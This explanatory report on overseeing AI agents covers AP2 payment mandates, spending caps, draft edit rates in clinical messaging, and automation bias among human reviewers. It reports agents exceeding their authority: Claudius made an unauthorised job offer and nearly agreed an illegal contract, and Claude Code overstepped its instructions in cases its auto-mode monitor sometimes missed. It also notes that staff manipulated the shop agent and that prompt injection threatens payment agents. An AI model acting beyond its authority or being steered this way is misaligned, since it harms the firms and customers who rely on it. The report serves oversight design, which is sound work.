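Caps inside one firm's gateway are little use to a seller who has never dealt with the agent. The seller and the bank that issued the card need proof of what the agent's owner has allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for such proof. Google launched it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body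 for sign-in standards, will continue the work.

AP2 covers purchases, so it would not apply to the refund agent, but the retailer might use it for another agent that reorders packaging. Suppose the retailer allows $200 an order, at most 12 monthly orders, and $1,000 in total, from two named suppliers. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a field for each of these limits, and others for the card and the dates. Twelve orders of $200 would come to $2,400, so the $1,000 cap is again the tighter limit.

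A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of what a person has authorised. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, describes how an agent buys with one when nobody is present:

1. The agent prepares an open mandate, which contains the limits and a key that identifies the agent.
2. A screen controlled by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the limits to the retailer's manager. She approves them and the software signs the mandate.
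3. Weeks later, the agent fills a basket at one of the suppliers, and the supplier signs the basket and its price.
4. The agent signs a closed mandate for this purchase, with the exact amount and the payee.
5. The firm that holds the card details, such as a digital wallet, compares the closed mandate with the limits. If it complies, the wallet releases a token that the supplier can use to collect the payment.

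In the last step, the wallet may pass the mandate to the card network, which can return a token restricted to this purchase. The supplier separately checks that the basket matches what the manager authorised. All these checks must run in ordinary code. The specification's *Security and Privacy Considerations* section assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage.

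A limit on one payment is easy to check because the documents contain both the amount and the limit. To check a limit on the total, the checker must also track what the agent has already spent. AP2 requires this, but software may not do it yet. Farigate, a small supplier of software that checks such mandates, says in its documentation that its product records budgets and repeat limits but doesn't yet enforce them across payments.

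AP2 also relies partly on the code around the agent to prevent double spending, in which an agent uses one open mandate for several purchases at once. That code must not sign a second purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Wallets and card networks may reject overlapping purchases, but the specification doesn't require them to. A buyer who relies on the limits should therefore ask whether the wallet rejects such purchases.

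AP2's documentation contains an error that could change a cap by a factor of 100. It defines the limit per payment in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. If one firm's software writes a $200 limit as 20,000 cents and another's reads the figure as dollars, the agent can spend $20,000 per payment.

BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival scheme from a banking standards body, criticises AP2 for having no way to revoke an agent's authority while the agent is running. BIAN uses the mandate names from AP2's first version, so its criticism may be partly out of date. AP2 now recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. That helps with a single purchase, but the packaging mandate has to stay valid for a year, so the retailer would want a quick way to cancel it.

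### Project Vend, a shop with a small budget

Anthropic has let an agent trade with real money since 2025, though on a small scale. In *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop made up of a small refrigerator and some baskets in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, found products, set prices and dealt with customers. Some of its limits existed only as instructions. The prompt, quoted in software developer Simon Willison's post on the project, included a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0 and an instruction not to order far more than the machine could hold. Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling metal cubes below cost.

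In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models and better tools, and the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Claudius still had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to approve every purchase. This put buying stock at the approval stage of the permission ladder, while Claudius had much more freedom over prices and discounts.

Anthropic then added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, to act as the shop's chief executive and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Seymour refused over 100 requests for leniency towards customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic says the two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind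 spots, and it suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour.

The experiment doesn't show how Claudius would have behaved under a fixed limit, because it used a second agent's approval rather than a cap. But it does suggest that discouraging one kind of generosity can push an agent towards another. If a retailer caps only refunds, its agent may hand out vouchers and free replacements instead. The daily cap of $5,000 should therefore cover the combined value of refunds, vouchers and replacements, with vouchers counted at face value and replacements at the retail price.

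Most of the shop's customers were Anthropic staff who enjoyed tricking it. Wall Street Journal reporters also got free goods when Anthropic let them test it. Ordinary customers are probably less inventive on average, but the refund agent will serve many more of them.

### What caps cannot bound

The worst ideas in Project Vend involved little money. An employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

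A cap of $300 would have allowed the $260 onion contract, but the shop could have owed more than that. It had agreed to pay the difference if the market price rose, and nothing in the proposed terms limited the price. At $2 a pound, it would have owed $540. A cap on payments would also have applied too late, because no money moved when the agents made the promise. The refund agent could make a similar mistake by telling a customer in writing that the firm will refund everyone who bought a certain kettle. The gateway would record a payment of $0 for that message, although the law might require the retailer to honour the promise.

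Disclosing data is similar. An email that sends one customer's address and order history to another costs nothing to send. Volume caps and recipient lists help, because an agent that can open only 100 customer records an hour, and email only the address on the order, can leak less. But they don't reduce the harm from a single leaked record, which could be serious if the customer is hiding from a violent partner. A cap on emails also does little to protect the firm's reputation if one rude reply to a bereaved customer spreads online.

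Caps also miss errors that keep spending low. An agent that wrongly refuses every refund never reaches a limit, while customers go without money the retailer owes them. The retailer can catch this with an alert for unusually low totals, such as fewer than 20 refunds on a day when the agent normally pays 50. Caps don't cover promises and other free-text replies, so the retailer has to rely on the draft stage for those.

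### Moving the caps with the stage

Little published guidance exists on how caps should change as an agent gains freedom. AP2 has budget fields but no recommended amounts, and the SEC's staff left the choice to each broker. The scheme below is a proposal for the refund agent rather than established practice.

| Stage | Value per refund | Refunds per day | Total per day | Most it can pay out in three days |
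|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and draft | The agent cannot pay | None | None | $0 |
| Approval | $250 with a clerk's yes, $1,000 with a team leader's | 130 | $6,000 | $18,000, if people approve it |
| Autonomous, at first | Under $20 | 50 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Autonomous, later | Under $50 | 200 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

At the approval stage, whoever approves a refund should have the authority to issue it themselves. Otherwise a clerk could use the agent to get around her own limit. The daily caps are about twice the normal traffic of 67 requests and $3,000. They protect the retailer if the gateway fails or clerks approve requests without reading them. If clerks can't properly check 130 proposals in a day, the cap on proposals should be lower.

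The caps then fall sharply when small refunds move to the autonomous stage, because the agent is losing its main safeguard and the retailer has not yet seen how it performs without one. Refunds that exceed the new caps go back to a clerk for approval, so customers still get their money. The retailer can later raise the caps one at a time, which makes it easier to find the cause if errors increase. The number of clean cases needed before each increase depends on the error rate the retailer is willing to accept.

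To set a daily cap on total refunds, the retailer can divide the loss it could bear by the number of days a fault might go unnoticed. If it could bear $3,000 and nobody checks the refunds between Friday evening and Monday evening, the cap should be $1,000 a day. But valid small refunds normally come to $1,250 a day, so the agent would reach this cap on most days. If someone also checked on Saturday evening, the longest gap between checks would be two days and the cap could rise to $1,500.

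Before applying any of these figures, the retailer could test the proposed caps on last year's refunds and count how many valid refunds would have needed a clerk. Other fields may cap something other than money, as Utah's prescription-renewal pilot does with its drug list and refill limits.

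## What draft acceptance and edit rates show

Caps limit the losses a faulty agent can cause, but the retailer also needs to know how often the agent is right. The draft stage provides some evidence at almost no extra cost, because the retailer can keep both the agent's draft and the reply the clerk sent. If they are identical, the clerk presumably found the draft good enough. If they differ, the changes show what she wanted to fix.

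Firms usually summarize these pairs as an acceptance rate (the share of drafts that people use) or an edit rate (the share of used drafts that people edit before using). Two firms with identical records can report very different figures.

### One hundred drafts

Suppose the refund agent drafts replies to 100 messages. Twenty need no reply, for example because the customer only wrote to say thanks. Clerks answer the other 80, writing 10 of the replies themselves without opening the draft. They open the remaining 70 drafts, discard 25 and use 45, sending 30 unedited and 15 after editing. Three of the 15 edits correct a material error, meaning one that would have harmed the firm or the customer.

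| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open rate | Opened ÷ produced | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Acceptance rate | Used ÷ opened | 45 of 70, or 64% |
| Discard rate | Discarded ÷ opened | 25 of 70, or 36% |
| Unedited-send rate | Sent unedited ÷ opened | 30 of 70, or 43% |
| Edit rate | Edited ÷ used | 15 of 45, or 33% |
| Material share of edits | Edits that correct a material error ÷ all edited drafts | 3 of 15, or 20% |

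The clerks sent 30 drafts without changing a word. Those were 30% of all the drafts, 43% of the drafts the clerks opened, 67% of the drafts they used and 38% of the replies they sent. The agent's supplier could truthfully advertise the 67% figure.

The 67% figure is the least useful for deciding on a promotion because it leaves out every draft that a clerk rejected. An agent could score 100% on it with one perfect draft and 99 useless ones. The 30% figure understates the agent's performance because it counts messages that needed no reply. Opened drafts are the fairest denominator, provided that "opened" means the clerk looked at the draft. The software can't determine this if the screen displays every draft automatically.

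### How often clinicians use drafts

Replies to patients are the best-studied case. Many hospitals let patients message their doctors through an online portal. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, offers a tool that uses a language model to draft replies. The clinician can start with the draft or with a blank reply.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. It counted a draft as used if the clinician clicked "start with draft", however much she then changed the text. The clinicians' individual rates of use, as a share of replies with a draft available, averaged 20%. Together they used about 1,400 drafts, which is 14% of the 9,621 replies with a draft available and 11% of all 12,844 replies. The average of individual rates is higher than the pooled 14%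 because it gives light users of the inbox as much weight as heavy ones. Clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts but had only about 17 each, while the doctors and advanced practitioners there had about 79 each and used 15%.

Clinicians at a Dutch university hospital seemed much keener to use drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians over 16 weeks and found that 58% began from the draft. But in more than half of those, less than 10% of the wording matched the draft, and some clinicians may have clicked the wrong button. Counting a draft as used only when the reply kept at least a tenth of it lowers the rate to 25%.

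In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) analysed ten months of records from 75 healthcare professionals in New York. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that there were more than 55,000 messages and that staff started with the draft in 19.4% of the cases where the tool showed one. The tool drafted an answer to every message, but 80% of the messages never received a reply, so staff could not have used more than 20% of all drafts, however good the drafts were.

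Use also varies by type of work. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) covered 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties and found average use of 38%, with 43% among clinicians and 33% among scheduling staff. Four studies of similar tools reported headline rates from 19% to 58%, partly because they counted use differently.

These studies ran in 2023 and 2024, mostly on GPT-4, and newer models probably write drafts that need less work. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, asked six clinicians to rate how much editing they expected answers to 51 messages to need, without knowing which system wrote them. On a four-point scale, where lower means less editing, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, and the hospital's own systems, which used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro,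 averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The clinicians estimated the effort and were not timed editing the drafts, so the size of any real saving is uncertain.

### Edit distance and the wrong digit

Edit distance is the number of words a person must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the reply she sends. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a share between 0% and 100%. Some software counts characters instead of words. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers commonly use edit distance and message length to describe how clinicians change drafts.

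Suppose the agent drafts this reply about the cracked kettle: "We will refund $45 to your card within five days." The amount and policy are right, but the clerk finds the reply cold. She sends "I'm so sorry about the cracked kettle. I will refund $45 to your card within five days. Thank you for your patience." She inserted 12 words and replaced one, so the edit distance is 13 out of 22 words, or 59%.

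The retailer also owes another customer $45, but the agent drafts the same sentence with $95 in it. The clerk changes the 9 to a 4. The edit rate is 10% because she changed one word in ten, or 2% if the software counts characters. In a 100-word reply, the same correction would change 1% of the words.

Edit distance therefore makes the first draft look about six times worse than the second. But the first would only have seemed curt, while the second would have cost the retailer $50. A manager who treats any edit below 10% as trivial would overlook wrong amounts in replies of ordinary length.

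Some measures of editing don't detect a corrected digit. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues report that clinicians "adjusted" a median of 18% of words in the drafts they largely kept, but they calculated this from the difference in length between the draft and the reply. Changing $95 to $45 leaves the length the same and would score 0%. Replies that clinicians wrote from a blank page scored 46%, less than the 51% for replies that began from a draft and kept almost none of it. The study also used two measures of word overlap, which would detect a changed figure but treat all words alike, so they don't separate changes to medical advice from other edits. In one of the study's examples, the draft advised a patient to wait for a virus to clear, which could take three weeks, before sending a stool sample. The doctor changed three weeks to four and added some sympathy.

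How much a draft is edited also depends on who edits it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of notes that software drafted from recorded clinic visits, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. The supplier's software reported this share for only 960 of the 7,545 notes. Patients and specialties differ, but a range that wide must also partly reflect physicians' editing habits.

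Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said they trimmed wordy drafts and replaced colloquial phrases to make their notes look professional. Doctors also disagree about tone. In a survey by Tai-Seale, Baxter, Vaida and colleagues (2024), reported in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, some disliked drafts that were "overly nice", while one felt better about sending messages with an empathic tone. The retailer should therefore compare edit rates between clerks before comparing them between months, because the overall rate will fall if a clerk who rewrites everything goes on holiday, even though the agent has not improved.

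### Weighting edits by severity

Edit distance goes wrong because it adds 1 for every changed word. The retailer can replace that 1 with the loss that the fault would have caused if the draft had gone out as written. The curt reply then scores $0 and the wrong digit $50, whatever the number of words. If a draft has several faults, their losses add up. Averaging over all the drafts that clerks opened gives a severity-weighted measure:

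severity-weighted edit cost = total loss that clerks prevented by editing or discarding drafts ÷ drafts opened

Discarded drafts belong in the total because a clerk is more likely to throw away a very bad draft than to repair it. In the set of 100, suppose clerks discarded 25 drafts, 20 because they preferred their own wording and five because of serious errors. The 25 discarded drafts and the 15 edited drafts make a total of 40.

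| Reason for the edit or discard | Drafts | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, length or format | 32 | $0 |
| Return instructions missing, so the customer would write again | 1 | $1 |
| Amount wrong, by $50 in one draft and $20 in the other | 2 | $70 |
| A $45 refund wrongly granted or refused | 4 | $180 |
| Another customer's address in the reply | 1 | $1,000 |
| Total | 40 | $1,251 |

The $1 is three minutes of a clerk's time at $20 an hour. The $1,000 is the retailer's estimate of what a privacy breach costs. Dividing $1,251 by 70 opened drafts gives about $18 a draft. If the retailer had looked only at edits to the 45 drafts that clerks used, it would have counted $71, or $1.58 a draft.

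One leaked address makes up 80% of the total, so the result depends heavily on the guess that a leak costs $1,000. If the guess were $100, the average would fall to about $5. A manager who wants to promote the agent could choose the figure that suits him, so the retailer should fix the weights before it collects the data. It should also report the number of most serious faults separately, because an average can hide them and 70 drafts are too few to show how often they occur. Even without the leak, clerks prevented an average loss of $3.59 a draft, which is more than the $1 cost of three minutes of review.

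Collecting the data takes a little more work than measuring edit distance. Ordinary code can flag any change to an amount, date or order number, but the clerk has to pick a reason from a short menu for every other edit and every discard. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, a content analysis from Ohio State University, is a possible model because it separates faults in building rapport from faults in delivering information.

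*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth College study, makes a similar split, scoring a draft's content (its specific facts and instructions) separately from its themes (such as empathy or questions about symptoms). Each score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the draft the clinician could keep with the share of her reply that the draft already covers. On 300 patient messages, three small models without special training averaged 0.58 for themes but only 0.10 for content. A draft could therefore share many of the reply's themes and still need almost complete rewriting.

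Seegmiller and colleagues compared each draft with a reply that a clinician wrote without seeing the draft, so their scores predict edits rather than measure actual ones. A clinician might well accept a draft that differs from what she would have written. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the team has yet to study how long doctors actually spend editing.

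The most frequent edits can also differ from the ones that take the longest. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each to edit, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because there were so many. Counting edits would lead a hospital to focus on scheduling, though a misread test result is likely to do more harm than a wrong appointment time.

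### Do accepted drafts save time?

The hospital studies give a retailer only weak grounds for assuming that clerks use drafts because they save time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that in the newest study, from Columbia University's medical centre, replies went out 29.5% faster when clinicians used the tool, but overall response times rose by 8.6% after its introduction.

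| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | Reply time before and during the pilot | 260 and 268 seconds; no significant change |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Blank replies and replies that kept at least a tenth of the draft | 157 and 153 seconds; no significant difference |
| Mandal and colleagues | Turnaround with and without the draft | 6.8% shorter with it |
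| *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* | Response time with drafts | 3 seconds shorter for clinicians, 23 for support staff |
| Columbia, in TechTarget | Turnaround when clinicians used the tool, and overall after its introduction | 29.5% shorter when used, 8.6% longer overall |

The two Columbia figures can both be right. TechTarget attributes part of the overall slowdown to reviewing drafts. Clinicians may also choose drafts mainly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. Suppose easy replies take 10 minutes and hard ones an hour. If clinicians use drafts only for the easy ones, drafted replies will look six times faster even if the tool saves no time. The study was retrospective (Overton, 2026, *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*), so the researchers could not assign drafts to messages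 at random.

In the Dutch records, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft spent a median of 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank page, but they first spent 53 seconds reading, compared with 34. Clinic notes may benefit more from drafts because they take longer to write. In the small orthopaedic study *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, physicians took 55 seconds to edit a drafted note and 81 to write one themselves.

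Staff may like drafts even when the drafts save no time. At Stanford, 73 clinicians answered surveys before and after the pilot, and their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. The pilot had no control group, so other changes that summer may have contributed. Still, editing a draft is probably less tiring than writing from scratch.

### Why did the clerk accept it?

Edit data have several strengths. The retailer's 2,000 requests a month would yield up to 2,000 pairs of drafts and replies. Unlike a purchased test set, these pairs would all come from the retailer's own customer requests and could be sorted by action type. Each edit also contains a correction that the retailer can use to improve the agent. In New York, staff used 12% of drafts at first and 20% after the developers refined the prompts. People also catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of research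 on voice-driven clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Drafts sent without edits are hard to interpret. A clerk may send a draft because it is right, or because it is adequate and improving it isn't worth another two minutes. In the second case, the retailer learns only that the draft was tolerable, which may be all it needs to know for a parcel-tracking reply.

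A clerk may also send a draft unedited because she is busy. If clerks send 60% of drafts unedited on quiet mornings and 85% on Friday afternoons, with the same mix of requests, the extra 25 points come from the workload rather than better drafts. The retailer can check this with the time stamps it already has, since a clerk who sends a 90-word draft four seconds after it appears has not read it.

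The hardest possibility to detect is that the draft changed the clerk's mind. Suppose a parcel arrives a week late and the policy allows either a $20 voucher or a full refund of the delivery fee. On her own, she would have refunded the fee, but the draft offers the voucher, which seems reasonable, so she sends it. The record shows perfect agreement, although the agent in effect made the decision. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* found that raters consistently saw empathy as a strength of the drafts, and she may check a warm, fluent reply less carefully than a clumsy one.

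Omissions are hard to notice because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, emergency doctors correcting 248 drafted notes added 18,140 words and deleted only 2,274. Those additions reflect only the gaps they noticed. Any gap they overlooked left the draft unedited, so it would count as a sign of quality. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes an experiment in which most physicians missed significant errors in drafts.

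### From drafting to approval

Suppose the agent improves, and over several months clerks send 92% of the drafts they open about damaged goods without editing them, with few material errors in the rest. This is good evidence for moving that action type to the approval stage. Clerks would probably have approved the drafts they sent unchanged if these had been proposals, so the retailer can expect about 92 proposals in 100 to go through without rework. Clerks would still see every refund before the money leaves, but they would no longer have to enter it by hand. At the 43% in the first example, they would have to reject or correct more than half of the proposals, so the change would hardly be worth making.

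Acceptance and edit rates for one type of action aren't evidence about other types. Clerks may edit almost nothing in replies about cracked kettles but nearly everything in replies to legal complaints, so an average of the two would be a poor guide to either.

A 92% unedited-send rate is also not enough, by itself, to let the agent send replies and pay refunds alone. Suppose clerks open 1,000 drafts and send 920 unedited. They correct or discard the other 80, which an autonomous agent would have sent. The retailer can examine those 80 and estimate what they would have cost, but it doesn't know how many of the 920 were wrong, because a mistake that a clerk overlooks leaves the same record as a correct draft. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the 920 against the orders and the returns policy, without seeing what the clerk decided.

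## Why results under human approval overstate readiness

Suppose the retailer has moved refunds for damaged goods to the approval stage. Over the next few months the agent proposes to pay 1,000 claims, and clerks reject or correct 20 of the proposals. A manager sees that 98% went through unchanged and argues that the agent will also do well without approval.

His conclusion follows only if four other things are true:

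- The clerks' corrections haven't made the agent's results look better than its own work.
- The proposals that clerks approved were correct.
- Later claims will resemble the ones in the log.
- The agent's task stays the same when clerks stop checking it.

### What an override rate measures

An override rate is the share of proposed actions that reviewers reject or correct. It depends on the reviewers as well as the agent:

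override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f

Here e is the agent's true error rate, c is the catch rate (the share of its errors that reviewers notice and stop), and f is the share of correct proposals that reviewers reject.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and clerks catch half of those and never reject a correct one. Then e is 4%, c is 50%, f is zero, and the override rate is 2%. A manager who takes 2% as the agent's error rate underestimates it by half. The clerks let 20 errors through, and without their review all 40 would have reached customers.

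The same log could come from a much better or much worse agent. The table keeps the 20 overrides and changes only the catch rate. Its last two rows use the approximate catch rates of doctors and software testers in two experiments described below.

| Catch rate | Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Errors that reach customers with review | Errors that reach customers without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
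| 50% | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 33% | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 13.6% | 147 | 127 | 147 |

In every row, removing the review adds exactly 20 errors, the ones the clerks were stopping. So if clerks never reject sound work, the manager can tell from the log how many errors the review prevents, but not how many the agent makes. At the catch rate in the last row, he could fairly say that the review achieves little, but he would be badly wrong to call the agent accurate.

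Complaints have the same weakness as a measure, since customers see only the errors that the clerks didn't correct. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore measure an agent's reliability together with a particular oversight policy. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Agents that perform almost equally well alone can need very different amounts of review, so equal results under review don't imply that the agents would do equally well alone.

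### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Biro and colleagues (2025) measured its effect by asking 20 primary care doctors to review 18 drafted replies to imaginary patients, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics, one draft misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Each error got past at least 65% of the doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the errors on average. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

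Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty messages without editing them. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the message but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the facts.

No real patient was at risk, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and rarer errors are probably easier to miss. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors' attention slipped because most drafts were fine.

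Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with faulty recommendations, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

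Good early results may also make reviewers trust a system too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, but a clerk who has just approved several hundred sound refunds is in a similar position.

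The effort of rejecting an agent's work also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. At the retailer, approving takes one click, while rejecting may mean working out the right amount and writing a new reply. The retailer could let clerks reject with one click and pass the claim to a colleague.

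A better display may speed up review without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. One participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, though the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These groups were small, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence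 that could expose a particular fault.

Firms can raise the catch rate by telling reviewers where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1 in which half of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other models' ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

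Not every study finds that people copy an AI's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help before a consultation with those of doctors who had none. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The trial involved real patients, so it deserves some weight against the simulations. But comparing the notes didn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors noticed.

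*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long stretches, so the retailer shouldn't assume that its clerks catch exactly a third of errors just because doctors did in one simulation. It has even less reason to assume that they catch every error, as the manager does when he treats a 2% override rate as a 2% error rate.

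### The habit of approving

In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern routine commands. Anthropic contrasts this approval rate with users' response to plans, 39% of which they reject. This suggests that people push back when a question seems worth their attention, although they may reject some plans only because they prefer a different approach.

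Anthropic tested whether people block dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

A drop like that would make the refund agent appear to improve. If 4% of its proposals are wrong and clerks catch 17% of the errors, they override about seven proposals in 1,000. If they become tired and catch only 5%, they override two. The override rate falls by 70%, although the agent's error rate is still 4%.

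Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, so the increase in sessions without approvals doesn't necessarily mean they are paying less attention.

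Anthropic has since automated many of these approvals. In auto mode, a second model checks commands and blocks those it considers dangerous. The main reason is approval fatigue, since developers can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. People who tire of the prompts often turn them off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts disabled, and 62% of users have at some point disabled them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. For many users, then, the alternative to an automatic check is no check. Anthropic also wants the agent to work longer without interruption, and says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though busier teams may be more likely to choose it.

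Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. Anthropic had earlier tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and auto mode missed 17% of them. The company said a user who carefully reviews every action would arguably be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

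Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own work at risk, so 13.6% may be lower than a firm would see among its own staff. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the conditions were equally artificial at the start.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the catch rate can also decline over months, because people who supervise a system lose the skills they need to correct it. The paper traces the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. A clerk who no longer settles claims herself may forget the exceptions in the returns policy. To keep clerks in practice, the retailer could have each of them settle some claims every week without the agent.

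If clerks approve everything without reading it, the agent is only formally at the approval stage. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that firms state an agent's level of autonomy as a claim that tests can disprove. Approval logs that show reflexive acceptance count as disproof.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even careful reviewers would leave gaps in the evidence. If a clerk refuses to refund a kettle that a customer says is cracked, the retailer may never learn whether the customer was telling the truth, because the customer sends the kettle back for warehouse staff to inspect only if the refund is approved.

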